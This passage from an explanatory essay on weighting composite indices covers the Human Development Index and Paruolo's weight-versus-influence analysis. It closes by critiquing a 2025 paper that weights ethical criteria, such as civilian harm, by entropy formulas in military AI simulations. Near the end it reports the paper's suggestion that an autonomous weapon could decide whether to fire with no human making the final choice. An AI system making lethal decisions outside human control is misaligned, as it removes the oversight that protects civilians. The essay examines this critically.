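But equal weights are not neutral, because they still set a rate of exchange that depends on the scales. The Joint Research Centre scores the two people in its first society on income from €0 to €100,000 and on health from 0 to 100 points. With equal weights, a point of health is worth €1,000, and the poorer but healthier person leads by 0.70 to 0.60. If the income scale ran from €30,000 to €60,000 instead, a point of health would be worth only €300, and the richer person would lead by 0.68 to 0.67.

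The Human Development Index has implied a strange trade-off between income and life expectancy. Until 2010, it added its three dimensions together, with income on a logarithmic scale. A 10 per cent rise in income therefore added the same amount to the score in any country, and a year of life expectancy was worth a fixed percentage of income. In money, this made a year of life worth more than twenty times as much in Belgium as in Côte d'Ivoire. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the index in 1997 for valuing life so much less in poor countries and for not making this judgment explicit.

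"Equal" weighting can also mean several things. Italy's statistical office publishes 134 indicators of wellbeing for the country's regions, divided unevenly among 12 dimensions, so an index can't weight both the dimensions and the indicators equally. Any indicator left out of the index has a weight of zero. Chowdhury and Squire called equal weighting "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong", although their own survey of researchers produced nearly equal weights.

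### Stated weight and actual influence

Paruolo and colleagues imagined a dean who gave three criteria equal weights, but the criteria did not have equal influence. They measured the same gap between weight and influence in six published indices. They defined an indicator's influence as the proportion by which the variance of the final scores would fall, on average, if that indicator could be held constant. The table gives some of their results.

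| Index | Indicator | Stated weight | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 81% |
| | GDP per person | 33% | 84% |
| *Times Higher Education* university ranking, 2008 | Opinion of academics | 40% | 81% |
| | Opinion of employers | 10% | 54% |
| | Citations per academic | 20% | 38% |
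| | Teachers per student | 20% | 21% |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrolment has a third of GDP's weight but almost the same influence. Because the four indicators are highly correlated, each ranks the countries in roughly the same order, and changing the weights makes little difference. In the university ranking, employers' opinions have half the weight of the number of teachers per student but more than twice the influence.

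Negative correlations between categories can almost cancel the effect of a weight. The Sustainable Society Index gave 2/7 of the weight to each of two categories, the sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world". Holding the first constant would reduce the variance of the index by about two thirds, but holding the second constant would reduce it by less than a tenth.

Paruolo and colleagues then calculated which weights would make each indicator's influence match its stated importance. For four of the five indices they tried, at least one weight would have to be negative. The Greek firms have the same problem. For the total to have the same positive correlation with all three criteria, the weights would have to be −0.19 for profitability, 0.57 for market share and 0.62 for productivity, so the index would penalise firms for being profitable.

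This is a strong argument against presenting weights as measures of influence, as index builders often do, but a weaker one against judged weights. Someone who would give up 10 points of return for a point of market share has no reason to change this rate just because the two are negatively correlated among eight firms. If the weights express a rate of exchange that stakeholders accept, unequal influence results from the data and does not need correcting. If the stakeholders wanted equal influence, the analyst has to tell them that no positive weights can provide it.

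The measure of influence does not support data-driven weights either. Paruolo and colleagues point out that principal component analysis chooses weights to maximise or minimise the variance of the index, so the weights do not reflect the values behind it. These weights are also difficult to explain. The builders of an index of product market regulation first used them, then switched to a simpler method.

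### Weighting ethical criteria by formula

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, apply entropy to decisions where the objection from values is strongest. They want to test military AI systems in very large numbers of simulated situations, where options can differ in ethical respects such as harm to civilians. A commander cannot weigh the options in every run, so a formula calculates the weights. Akay and colleagues accept, though many people would find it disturbing, that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then vary little.

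Akay and colleagues defend the approach on three grounds. The commander approves the measures and their ranges beforehand, and the ranges are supposed to reflect how important each ethical dimension is. The commander also makes the final choice from a few options after the simulation. Their weights depend on how much a measure varies between situations for the same option, whereas ordinary entropy weighting uses how much the options' average scores differ.

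Their example ranks two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon by two criteria, force protection and proportionality. Force protection stands for the military advantage of engaging the enemy, and proportionality stands for how far an attack is ethically permissible. The average scores are 15 and 4 in scenario 1, and 8 and 10 in scenario 2. The first three rows of the table show the weights and totals from their three formulas. The last row uses 1 minus the entropy, as ordinary entropy weighting does.

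| Formula | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference in entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| 1 minus entropy | 0.38 | 0.62 | 8.15 | 9.25 |

Akay and colleagues say that a criterion should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for all options. But entropy is highest when the variances are equal, so their first formula gives such a criterion a high weight. Using 1 minus the entropy instead follows their principle and reverses the ranking. Their third formula gives equal weights whenever there are only two criteria, whatever the data.

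The second formula is presented as the one that includes human judgment, and it also ranks scenario 2 first. But the expert estimates how each criterion's variance divides between the scenarios, and the formula gives more weight to the criterion on which the simulation differs more from that estimate. Proportionality gets a weight of 0.93 because the expert's estimate was further off for that criterion. A criterion that the expert predicted perfectly would get no weight.

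The commander's approval of the ranges is the strongest part of the defence, but it weakens the case for a formula. If the ranges already express how important each criterion is, the scores are in comparable units and the analyst can add them. Weights of 0.54 and 0.46 would then change the trade-off between criteria that the commander approved.

The commander's final choice is a safeguard only for the options that reach the commander, and the weights help determine which ones do. Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous system could use the method, with or without a human's prior estimates, to decide whether to fire, in which case no person would make the final choice.

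Judged weights can still be used in simulations, even though a commander cannot answer questions in every simulated situation. The commander can set the weights once, before the simulation starts, and the computer can apply them in every run. The phone network in *COHERE* used AHP weights in this way, and its priorities stayed the same even when the measurements hardly differed between the options. If the commander is unsure, the computer can repeat the simulation with several sets of weights and report which options depend on the choice of weights.
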